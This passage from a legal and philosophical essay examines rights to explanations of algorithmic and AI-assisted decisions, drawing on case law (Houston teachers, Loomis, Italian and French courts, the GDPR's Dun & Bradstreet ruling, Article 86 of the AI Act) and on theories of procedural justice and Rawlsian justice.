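These explanations are most useful to legislators, courts and campaign groups, who can object to a bad rule before it has harmed many people. Strandburg admits that they can't replace reading the rule itself, as the asthma example shows. The parent also can't learn from them whether the authority made a mistake with this file. But the authority's basic error was using a fraud model to decide who needs care. A published account of the rule would have exposed that error without any analysis of the parent's score.

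### When a language model writes the reasons

Unlike the fraud model, which produces only a number, a large language model can write the whole letter. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that machine-generated explanations fail to do most of what legal reasons are for. They say the duty to give reasons works mainly by putting pressure on a human decision-maker, which a machine doesn't feel. But a machine's explanations can make an authority seem legitimate, and language models are especially good at writing convincing ones. The paper concludes that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

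Their argument is strongest when nobody reviews the machine's decision. In practice, authorities usually plan to keep a person involved. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google cloud service in unemployment benefit appeals. The software would draft a ruling from the hearing transcript and evidence, approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the draft and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

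Five minutes is too short to review a disputed case properly. A one-hour hearing produces roughly 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read, so a referee who had not held the hearing could not check the draft against the transcript in that time. The plan also makes it easier to agree than to disagree, because only disagreement triggers an investigation.

Errors of fact would be particularly serious. Experts quoted in the press warned that a Nevada court might be unable to overturn a mistaken ruling that the referee had simply signed, because it can't substitute its own judgment for hers. Pasquale notes that staff of two US federal judges have already used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and mentioned people who were not involved in the case.

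A draft can also get every fact right without reporting why the system reached its result. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* (Pesch, 2025) describes two ways to build a drafting system, using a building permit as the example. In one, a separate component decides whether to grant the permit, and the language model then writes an explanation for that decision. In the other, the language model drafts the decision and the explanation together.

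Under the first design, the explanation can be faithful only if the separate component also passes on the grounds for its output. A system of explicit rules could do this, but an opaque fraud model could not. If the care authority told a language model to write refusals for every claim that scored above 0.60, the language model would find something like the day-centre report to cite in each file. The authority would then produce misleading letters much faster than our official could.

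The second design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Pesch points out that nobody can trace with certainty how a particular input to a language model led to a particular output. Asking the model to explain its reasoning does not solve this, because the explanation is more output that someone would have to check.

The authority can check whether the system's stated reasoning is complete by changing the file. Suppose it runs the parent's claim through the system 100 times with the fraud score in the file and 100 times without it. If the system refuses the claim 80 times with the score and 30 times without it, and none of the drafts mention the score, then the stated reasoning left out something that influenced the result. The test detects only influences that somebody thinks to test, so a good result would not prove that the reasoning was complete.

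There is nevertheless a good case for allowing language models to write drafts. A person can check a chain of legal reasons without knowing how it was produced. In one of Pesch's examples, a data protection authority fines a company for processing personal data unlawfully. The processing was unlawful because the company had no valid consent, and the consent was invalid because the company had ticked the consent box in advance. An official can check each step against the file and the law. If she finds that the steps hold and imposes the fine because of them, they are her reasons, even though a machine drafted them.

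Such drafts could also be better than the boilerplate that people often receive now, since a language model can write a full explanation for each case. Pesch adds that people could use the same technology to understand decisions and draft complaints, which would most help those who can't afford a lawyer. She considers it an open question whether language models are good enough at legal reasoning for these tasks. Even if they are, her proposal depends on an official who assesses each draft thoroughly and is free to reach a completely different decision.

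### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

Pasquale thinks that checking a draft for errors is not enough. In many cases, he argues, the responsible person should work out the reasons herself, in response to arguments from the people affected. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a fine for a driver caught on camera running a red light or an online application for a fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human without much delay.

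Pasquale rejects the comparison between the software and a law clerk, who often drafts rulings for a judge. He argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experience of, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text and can't appreciate what a refusal would mean for someone. The claim that models only predict text becomes less convincing as their legal work improves. He also argues that in some areas of law the decider must consider the case personally, however capable the clerk or the model is.

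His main authority is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a plan to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. First Nations women objected that the land was sacred, but would not publicly disclose their grounds. A statute required the responsible minister to consider people's representations. The minister relied on a summary of key representations, and the court held that this was not enough.

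Justice Burchett said the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to apply his own mind to them: "He cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others." Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations.

This duty covers what the duty to give reasons misses in the care-allowance case. A fraud score is an assessment of a claim's worth made by something other than the official. If the care statute required the official to consider the parent's evidence, and a court read that statute the way the Australian court read the heritage statute, he would have broken the law by letting the score determine the outcome, even if his letter was sound.

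But *Tickner* interprets a particular statute, and it's not clear how far the principle extends. In a later immigration case, the submissions were more than 700 pages long, and Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page. He would require the minister to consider the core arguments and the points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the country needs more ministers, or parliament should let other people decide.

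British and Australian courts can also intervene when an official follows a tool so closely that he no longer exercises his own discretion. American law has no such doctrine. Pasquale points out that under *State Farm* an agency must "articulate" its explanation, and takes the word to suggest that somebody has to think. That is a weak basis for a duty to think, because an agency could articulate an explanation that a machine had written.

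Any such duty would be hard to enforce, since a court usually sees only the finished ruling. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits", but doubts that auditors could reliably tell when someone had rubber-stamped a decision. He also thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way to cope with too much work. Records of how long each person spent on a file would at least reveal the worst cases, such as a referee who signs a twelve-page draft ninety seconds after opening it, too soon to have considered anyone's arguments.

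## Where existing legal rights to an explanation come from

Some of the rights people can use to demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision come from the duty to give reasons, or from the constitutional guarantees around it. Judges created most of these by applying existing law. Legislators created other rights out of concern about discrimination by lenders or organisations' use of personal data, and these often require a different kind of explanation.

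### Teachers in Houston and a sentence in Wisconsin

In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered a complaint very similar to Sarah Wysocki's. Houston's school district scored teachers with a value-added model owned by a private company, SAS, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The teachers' union sued, and the district asked the judge to reject the case without a trial.

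The judge let one claim go ahead, which was about due process. The US Constitution forbids public bodies to take away someone's property without due process, and a teacher's contract can give her a kind of property in her job. Due process includes a fair chance to show that the evidence against her is wrong. A score could be wrong because of bad data entry or faulty code, and the teachers had no way to find out. The district had also told them that it could not recalculate one teacher's score without rerunning the figures for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

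The judge thought that if the teachers won at trial, the district would have to stop dismissing people over secret scores, but SAS would not have to reveal its code. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The union also argued that the model was too unreliable to use, but it lost that claim because the Constitution lets public bodies use quite blunt measures as long as they are rational. So the teachers had a right to only one of the two things Sarah Bax had asked for. They could check how the district had arrived at the number, but the district didn't have to justify judging them by it.

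A year earlier, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had applied the same guarantee to a criminal sentence but required less. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted its inputs, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing the weights.

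The court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and records used to produce the score. It held that judges may consider such a score but must not let it decide the sentence, and must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a score must warn the judge about the tool's limitations.

The main difference between the cases is that a score could end a teacher's job in Houston, whereas Loomis's score was officially only one consideration among several. To limit the score to that role, the Wisconsin court relied on the judge's existing duty to explain a sentence. But a judge can list ordinary factors after the score has swayed her, just as the care authority's official cited the day centre.

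### Italy and France

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, was stricter in 2019. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Nobody could explain to the teachers why some of them ended up far from home, in kinds of school they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearby.

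Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, notes that Italian courts regard automation as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration because it is efficient. But the Council of State held in April 2019 that an algorithm of this kind is an administrative rule in technical form. People must therefore be able to know the rule, and a judge must be able to review it.

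In December the court added that suppliers cannot object on grounds of commercial confidentiality. As Zußner and Wang (2026) report in *Case 2*, it reasoned that a firm that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. This reasoning derives the duty to explain very directly from older administrative law, although the December rulings also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

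France's Constitutional Council had gone further in one respect in 2018, when it reviewed a law that let authorities make more decisions by algorithm alone. Senators had objected that a self-learning system would in effect write its own rules. The Council upheld the law on certain conditions. An authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to the person concerned. Authorities therefore may not base a decision solely on a system that revises its own rules without their supervision and approval.

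The Italian court addressed what an authority must disclose about its tool. The French ruling also restricts which tools an authority may use. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues for a similar restriction across Europe. Post hoc explanations of complex models are only approximations, so he would allow fully automated decisions only where people can interpret the model.

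The French restriction covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, so the care authority might avoid it by having an official sign the letter. But in France the parent could still ask how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, and how it weighted each factor in this case, unless the answer would reveal a legally protected secret.

### One refused licence in ten countries

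Ferrari Zumbini (2026) led a comparison of how legal systems deal with automated decisions by public authorities. In one of the project's invented cases, Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI system assesses the area's population density, traffic and economic conditions, along with her circumstances, and recommends refusing the licence. The local authority follows the recommendation, tells her only that a licence would be "contrary to the public interest", and refuses to let her see the program. Lawyers from ten countries, and one writing about the EU's institutions, predict what a court would do.

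Most of them expect the refusal to fail, usually because the authority has not given proper reasons. They rely mainly on law written for human officials. The Chinese answer, for example, cites a 2021 ruling on a gas licence that did not involve AI. A housing bureau had stressed the danger of liquefied gas, but the court held that the bureau had not shown which legal condition the applicant failed to meet. Conticelli compares the answers and finds that in most countries a decision must meet the same legal standards whether officials worked by hand, applied fixed rules by computer or used AI. In a companion case about a website that refuses a restaurant owner a Covid bonus, hardly any legal system treated machine learning differently from fixed rules.

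The answers differ much more on two practical questions: whether Ms Tramp could see the program's source code, and whether the authority could save its decision by having a person supply reasons after she had gone to court. The table gives the predictions of Zußner, Wang and their fellow contributors where they answered both questions.

| Legal system | Access to the source code | Reasons first given in court |
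|---|---|---|
| Austria | Not needed for adequate reasons | Cannot cure the refusal, but the court decides the application itself |
| China | Yes, unless it is a protected state or trade secret | Not allowed |
| EU institutions | Possibly, or an account of how the program works | Probably not allowed |
| Germany | Probably neither necessary nor sufficient | At most, the reasons that actually led to the refusal |
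| Italy | Yes | Risky if they differ from the original reasons |
| Netherlands | Not automatically, but she must get the data and choices specific to her case | The court annuls the refusal but may leave its effects in place |
| United Kingdom | Uncertain if a private firm owns it | Normally not allowed |
| United States | Unlikely if a private firm owns it | Not allowed |

The American contributors cite Loomis's case to show that private firms can usually protect their programs from disclosure, even when a public authority uses them. If the government had built the program itself, Ms Tramp would have a better chance of getting an explanation, though probably a general one and not the code. This is the opposite of the Italian position. An American authority could largely avoid explaining its decisions by buying software instead of writing it.

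The German contributors doubt that a page of source code would help Ms Tramp or the court understand the refusal. The Austrian contributor thinks she needs a clear account of the factors that counted against her.

In Spain, a program called Bosco checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for its source code. A national court refused in 2024, citing intellectual property and security. It added that the program was only a tool, and that courts could still review the decisions made with it. The Spanish Supreme Court reversed this in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio access. Civio had relied on the public's right of access to official information. Unlike the duty to give reasons, that right lets people check a program for errors even if it has never made a decision about them.

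Ms Tramp's case is good evidence that authorities can't use software as an excuse for giving no reasons, but weaker evidence that the older duty can deal with opaque models. The contributors were predicting rulings, and some noted that their courts had not yet faced such a case. The authority's single vague sentence would also have been inadequate even if an official had come up with it unaided.

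German law does not allow full automation where the authority has discretion, and the German contributors treat Ms Tramp's refusal as fully automated because the algorithm did the weighing. If the law did allow it, they say, the authority would have to find out the true reasons for the algorithm's refusal and present them to the court. If the system was too opaque for that, the court would forbid the authority to use it when deciding the application again. Courts rarely investigate officials' true reasons so closely, so the duty to give reasons would be stricter for algorithms than for the officials it first applied to.

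The real case most like the care authority's has yet another legal basis. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined data from different agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped its use because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The court relied on the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and did not need to find that anyone had received an inadequate letter.

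### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating on grounds of sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to a statement of reasons. Congress wanted to make it harder for lenders to hide unlawful reasons, and to help applicants learn what was wrong with their credit so that they could improve it. Neither purpose has much to do with how officials should use public power.

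The lender must give specific reasons, and the American contribution to Zußner and Wang stresses that these must be the factors it actually used. The lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official commentary on the rules, it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently or explaining why recent movers might be less likely to repay.

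American credit law therefore requires lenders to say accurately what caused a decision, but not to justify it. The duty to give reasons is almost the reverse, because an official has to connect the decision to a legal ground, but courts seldom check whether he actually decided on that ground. If the care authority were a lender, it would have to tell the parent about the late forms and the changes of address, but would not have to justify relying on them.

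### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

The GDPR's right to an explanation goes back to a French statute of January 1978 on data processing, which gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used the results against them. France enacted a comparable statutory duty for officials to give reasons for administrative decisions eighteen months later, in July 1979, so that duty can't have been the model for the 1978 right. But both laws belonged to a series of reforms that opened up the French administration, which suggests a common source. An EU directive of 1995 then gave people throughout the Union a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them, and the GDPR replaced the directive in 2018.

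Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation applies to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Banks and employers must comply with it, as must public authorities. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that the word "solely" limits the right's use in court, since it would cover a "robot judge" but not the far more common systems that only assist human judges.

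The EU's Court of Justice has made the limit less strict. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The same reasoning could cover the parent's fraud score, even though an official signed the refusal.

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision, or only to a general description of the system. The clearest statement of the stronger right, "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", is in the preamble, which is not binding. The Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated the customer a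 poor risk. When the customer asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets.

The court held that there is "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

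Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the court described the right's main purpose as enabling people to contest the decision. This is close to what courts said about reasons in *Heylens* and *Doody*. But the GDPR would entitle the parent to an account of the score like the engineer's, whereas administrative law would require the authority to say why the child did not meet the statutory test.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Article 22 currently prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind, with a few exceptions. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, the proposal would allow them under certain conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

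An early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop these changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the amendments were not yet law.

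### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap that the GDPR leaves, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording, under which a person can ask the "deployer" (the organisation that uses the system) to explain clearly what part the system played in the decision, and what the decision's main elements were.

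Three conditions limit this right. First, the system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure. The list covers uses in fields such as employment, education, policing, migration, essential services and the courts. Second, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Third, the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to decide who gets essential public benefits, so it would probably cover the care authority's model, but probably not Ms Tramp's kiosk.

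The "main elements of the decision" could include its legal grounds as well as the model's contribution. If courts read the phrase that way, an explanation under Article 86 would resemble an official's statement of reasons more closely than one under the GDPR does. The drafting history offers little guidance because, according to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the article was added to the Act late. Douglas sees both EU laws as an attempt to extend to automated decisions the safeguards people already expect when humans decide about welfare, jobs or schooling.

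It is hard to say whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer protection, had told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act as a whole still became applicable on 2 August, but the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are in the first three sections of Chapter III, while the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, as the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows.

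Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that no system in Annex III will legally count as high-risk until December 2027, and that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the annex already lists the relevant systems, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed the right if they had wanted to. The bank's reading fits the purpose of the delay, which was to give organisations more time, but the applicant's reading fits the structure of the amendment better, because the amendment did not change the timetable for Chapter IX.

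### Why a bank would owe what an official owes

Credit law, the GDPR and Article 86 all require private firms to explain decisions. One could object that this stretches the duty to give reasons too far, because that duty comes with public authority. Officials use power that belongs to the public, and they can force people to comply, so they have to account for what they do. A shopkeeper who won't stock your jam is deciding about her own shelves, and unless she discriminates unlawfully, she can refuse for a bad reason or for none.

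The American constitutional guarantee of due process binds only the state, so a private school in Houston could have dismissed teachers over the same secret scores without violating it. Mashaw's argument about democracy also fits officials much better than banks, since nobody expects a bank's decisions to serve a common purpose. Someone who thinks only the state owes people reasons can still accept the rules for lenders as useful consumer regulation, like food labelling, which a legislature may repeal if the costs turn out to be too high. But they would deny that a loan applicant has a moral right to the explanation.

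Vredenburgh replies, on the basis of non-voluntary dependence, that what matters is whether people can realistically avoid the decision-maker's power, not who owns the institution. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case could have tried another phone company, but if all the phone companies buy their assessments from the same agency, the next one will probably refuse too. Workers are often in a similar position, because most people have to work for somebody. In Spain, companies must tell works councils, which represent employees, about the parameters and rules of any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or job security. This right comes from labour law and gives the explanation to the workers' representatives instead of to each worker.

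The common law recognised a similar dependence long before credit scores. It required innkeepers to take in any traveller unless they had reasonable grounds to refuse, since a traveller at night may have nowhere else to go. This shows that private owners do not always have complete discretion. But the innkeeper's duty was to provide a room, which helps a traveller more than an explanation would. Defenders of the objection could argue that people likewise need credit and jobs more than explanations, and propose more competition or a public lender.

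That answer is only partly convincing. Even a public lender would have to refuse some people, and an applicant who doesn't know why one lender refused her can't tell whether another is worth trying. But the reply from dependence has an awkward consequence, because if a bank can say less when other banks use different scoring models, its duty depends on what its competitors do.

### Trust and incomplete consent

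Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, reply with an argument based on consent, which doesn't depend on the firm's power. Companies ask people to consent to the use of their data. They argue that people always consent to a particular act as it has been explained to them, as when a patient agrees to an operation after the surgeon has described it. In their view, consent therefore already entitles people to an explanation in advance.

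Companies that use machine learning can't fully explain in advance what they will do with people's data. They use it partly because it finds patterns that nobody predicted, and they may later use the data for new purposes. Kim and Routledge conclude that people who click "accept" give incomplete consent. The two borrow the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that asking for consent also invites trust, much as making a promise does. The company asks the customer to rely on it to behave properly in situations that neither can foresee.

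Accepting this invitation is reasonable only if there is some evidence that the company will answer for its conduct. Kim and Routledge argue that its willingness to give explanations *afterwards* is such evidence. They derive two rights from this.

People whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial" explanation. Without one, they can't tell who is responsible or what needs correcting, and a sincere apology has to include an account of what happened. One example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019. Her husband got a credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination by the bank behind the card, so Hansson may not have been wronged. But she could hardly have known that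 without an explanation, which makes it harder to reserve remedial explanations for people who have been wronged.

Kim and Routledge's second right, to an "updating" explanation, avoids this problem because it applies even if no one has been harmed. They compare the customer to a patient who agreed to let surgeons remove some tissue. If researchers later find a use for the tissue, the patient should be able to learn of this and refuse. Likewise, customers should be able to find out what a company has been doing with their data and then decide whether to keep trusting the company.

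Kim and Routledge also show what such explanations might contain, using a simple weighted model like a regression. A general explanation names the characteristics with the largest weights. A specific one names those with the largest effect on a particular applicant's score, which may be different. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and length of credit history a weight of 0.3, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant whose income is 0.5 below average and whose credit history is 3 below average loses 0.4 points for income and 0.9 for credit history. Credit history lowered this applicant's score more, even though income has the larger weight. They admit that most modern models are not this simple.

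Kim and Routledge claim that readiness to explain is "unique" in helping to assure people that they can trust a company. This is doubtful, because inspections by a regulator could also provide assurance, and might be more reliable than the company's own account. Kim and Routledge themselves suggest giving a trusted third party, such as the government, a right to explanations, on the model of the American agency that approves medicines. They also concede that many data companies make their money from surveillance and manipulation, which explanations alone would not fix. At best, explanations would give people reason to trust these companies less.

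The right Kim and Routledge defend is in some ways much broader than an official's duty to give reasons. It extends to people nobody has made a decision about. For example, someone who proves she is human by picking out traffic lights in pictures may be producing training data for driverless cars or military drones, and Kim and Routledge think she is entitled to know that. The duty to give reasons couldn't be the source of such a right, because there is no decision to give reasons for.

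But they accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where the organisation does not need consent, and public authorities often don't need it. The care authority does not ask families to agree to a fraud check, and a court does not ask defendants to agree to a sentence. The argument from trust may therefore justify demanding explanations from Facebook, but the parent would have to rely on the duty to give reasons or on the moral right that Vredenburgh defends.

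## What established theories of justice ask of AI explanations

The parent could also appeal to a theory of justice. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a procedure fair, an institution just or a government legitimate. Few of them had AI in mind, but their theories have implications for what an authority should explain when it uses AI.

### Three questions about fair procedures

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of its outcome. Metikoš and van Domselaar apply four accounts of it to AI systems that assist judges, and ask three questions about each. Should litigants get an explanation of how the system works in general, or of its output in their own case? Must the explanation be faithful to what the system did, or is a plausible approximation enough? And should courts use interpretable models, which are simple enough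 for people to follow directly, even if those models are less accurate?

Two systems illustrate the first question. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict how a case will end, but its users can get only a general explanation of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law, and gives specific reasons for each result. Because a language model writes these reasons, they may not reflect how the system reached the result.

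### Explanations as a way to correct errors

Utilitarians judge an explanation by whether its benefits to society outweigh its cost. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss the legal scholar Richard Posner's version of this view, in which a good procedure minimizes the sum of the harm that wrong decisions do to society and the direct cost of running the courts. Suppose that explaining 10,000 refusals costs €300,000 and leads to 40 wrong ones being corrected. The explanations are worth giving if a wrong refusal costs society more than €7,500 on average.

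For utilitarians, specific explanations are usually more useful because they help people find errors in their own cases, though a general explanation might show that a system is too unreliable to use at all. Unfaithful explanations aren't worth providing, since people may use their appeals to contest a factor that barely affected the output. An interpretable model is worth using only if it doesn't leave people worse off overall. Utilitarians could even accept an opaque system that makes mistakes nobody can contest, if it saves judges enough time.

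Utilitarians would also spend less on explaining minor traffic cases than cases that set a precedent. But small mistakes add up when a faulty tool affects every case, so utilitarians have a strong reason to pay for a way to find its faults.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people have a right to win when the law is on their side, even if society as a whole would be better off if they lost. A wrong decision does them what he called "moral harm", an injustice beyond any distress they feel, and savings elsewhere can't make up for it. But he did not think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, since a society has other things to spend money on. Voters and their representatives may decide how much to spend on preventing moral harm, as long as they spread the risk equally over the population. The care authority's model probably fails this condition, because it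 concentrates the risk of a wrong refusal on families who move house or file forms late.

Dworkin's account also supports specific and faithful explanations, because people need them to show that a decision about them was wrong. But it rules out an interpretable model that would lead to many more wrong decisions.

Both accounts have trouble with what critics call the "transparency fallacy". Few litigants or their lawyers could find a fault in software even with a good explanation. If explanations matter only because they help to correct errors, someone who can't use an explanation for that purpose has no claim to one.

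### Explanations as a form of respect

Like Mashaw, dignitarians think that a fair procedure respects people as rational agents, and that this matters even when it doesn't improve the outcome. On their view, a court must therefore let people take part in working out the facts and applying the law. A general description of the software doesn't help people do this, so dignitarians too would favour specific explanations.

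These explanations may not need to be faithful, however. Litigants already have to argue with a judge's stated reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues would apply the same standard when a judge relies on AI. She would have to say why she relied on its output, and a plausible approximation of how the system reached that output would give both sides something to discuss. Interpretable models would then be welcome but not required.

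The relational account, which Metikoš and van Domselaar take mainly from the philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, starts from people's dependence on each other. Our sense of our own worth depends partly on how others, including courts and benefits offices, treat us. A fair procedure therefore has to be impartial, trustworthy and respectful, and give people "voice", which means that the authorities listen attentively to their views even when those views can't change the result.

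On this account, it matters most that people can understand the explanation. If a claimant asks how the system applied the benefit rules to her, it is useless to tell her that a neural network breaks text into small units and processes them. It may also be insulting, because it implies that only people who know about computers deserve a hearing. Specific explanations do better here as well, though a plain description of how auditors tested the system could help show that it is trustworthy.

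Meyerson and Mackenzie say that being trustworthy in this sense requires people to feel that the authorities care about them and want to be fair, but doesn't necessarily require honesty. An unfaithful explanation could therefore be good enough, and the account gives little guidance on whether to accept a less accurate model to get a faithful explanation.

Both accounts face the charge of "procedural fetishism", valuing a procedure so much that it legitimises bad results. For example, a court could courteously assure a man that its profiling tool is unbiased, and discuss it with him at length, while the tool profiles him by ethnicity. The experiments in which empty placebo reasons made a refusal seem fairer suggest that this danger is real.

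Dignitarians have a better reply than the one Metikoš and van Domselaar give them. If respecting people means letting them reason about their own situation, an authority that knowingly gives them a false account of it does not respect them, for the same reason that Kant's borrower, who promises to repay money he knows he can't, does not respect the lender. Dignitarians could therefore insist that an authority at least admit when an explanation is only an approximation.

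### Why Metikoš and van Domselaar favour the relational account

Metikoš and van Domselaar nevertheless choose the relational account, with changes. They think it deals best with people's unequal ability to use a procedure. Contesting an AI system takes knowledge, money and time, and the people who most often have to do it may have the least of all three. They mention the growing use of AI in migration cases. An account based on an ideally rational litigant tends to leave out someone who has a disabled child to look after and no lawyer.

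To avoid procedural fetishism, they also consider whether outcomes are correct. They conclude that litigants need specific and faithful explanations based on interpretable models, even if these models are sometimes less accurate, and that courts should help people use the explanations. Otherwise, explanations could become "procedural sedatives", which make people feel better about decisions that remain unjust.

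They suggest that accuracy might not suffer in the end, because people who understand a system can correct its mistakes. That depends on how many mistakes they catch. Suppose an opaque model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and an interpretable one gets 60 wrong. If appeals correct 2 of the opaque model's errors and 20 of the interpretable model's, 48 people are left with a wrong decision under the opaque model and 40 under the interpretable one. But if appeals correct only 5 of the interpretable model's errors, 55 people are left with a wrong decision under that model. The transparency fallacy is a reason to expect the lower number of corrections unless claimants get expert help.

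It's also unclear how much of this conclusion depends on the relational account. The demand for faithful explanations comes from the concern with outcomes, which the relational account lacked. Dworkin's condition that a society spread the risk of moral harm equally already gives courts a reason to help people who can't defend themselves. The relational account differs more clearly from the others when a claimant would certainly have lost. A utilitarian sees no point in explaining that decision to her, but on the relational account she still deserves to understand it and to respond.

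### Gabriel and the publicity condition

A court or an office could treat every claimant fairly under rules that are themselves unjust. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, turns to Rawls's theory of just institutions. Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, which is the way its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the economy, together assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Outside this structure, people are relatively free to pursue their own aims.

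Rawls paid little attention to technology, which *A Theory of Justice* mentions only three times. Gabriel argues that this was a mistake, because the institutions in the basic structure consist of people and technology that affect each other. For example, when a lender's system labels someone a bad risk, the lender charges her more, which makes her more likely to default. AI used in lending, welfare or criminal justice changes how these institutions distribute benefits and burdens, so Rawls's existing principles for the institutions apply to the AI too.

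Gabriel takes from Rawls two reasons to apply principles of justice to a practice, and argues that both apply to many AI systems. The first is the need to maintain "background justice". Even if every individual bargain is fair, their combined effect over time can leave some people so badly off that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer, and their consent then means very little. A just society needs institutions that counteract this tendency, and systems that assess people for credit, insurance and benefits now do part of that work. These systems use a person's past choices to help decide what options that person has next. If a family misses a payment because of an illness, a lower score may lead to a more expensive loan and then to more missed payments. Without principles to govern them, such systems can worsen the inequality that the institutions are supposed to limit.

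The second ground is a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life. AI systems help decide who loses food subsidies, how much healthcare someone receives and whom the police watch. A single such decision can matter a great deal even if it does not affect the long-run distribution of wealth.

Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it, so that nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Because the state enforces its rules by coercion, he also requires that citizens be able to know and accept the grounds of the institutions that shape their lives. AI systems that fall under Rawls's principles have to meet this publicity condition, which is difficult for opaque hiring and credit systems. Gabriel therefore sees the demand for explanations of AI as part of what citizens are more generally entitled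 to from such institutions.

People with very different moral views must be able to accept the grounds for a decision, as well as know them. For example, a company's wish to increase its profits could not justify using an opaque system to allocate public housing. Gabriel also infers that those who develop and deploy these systems have a duty to test them beforehand and to explain in nontechnical terms how well they perform, so that the public can debate them.

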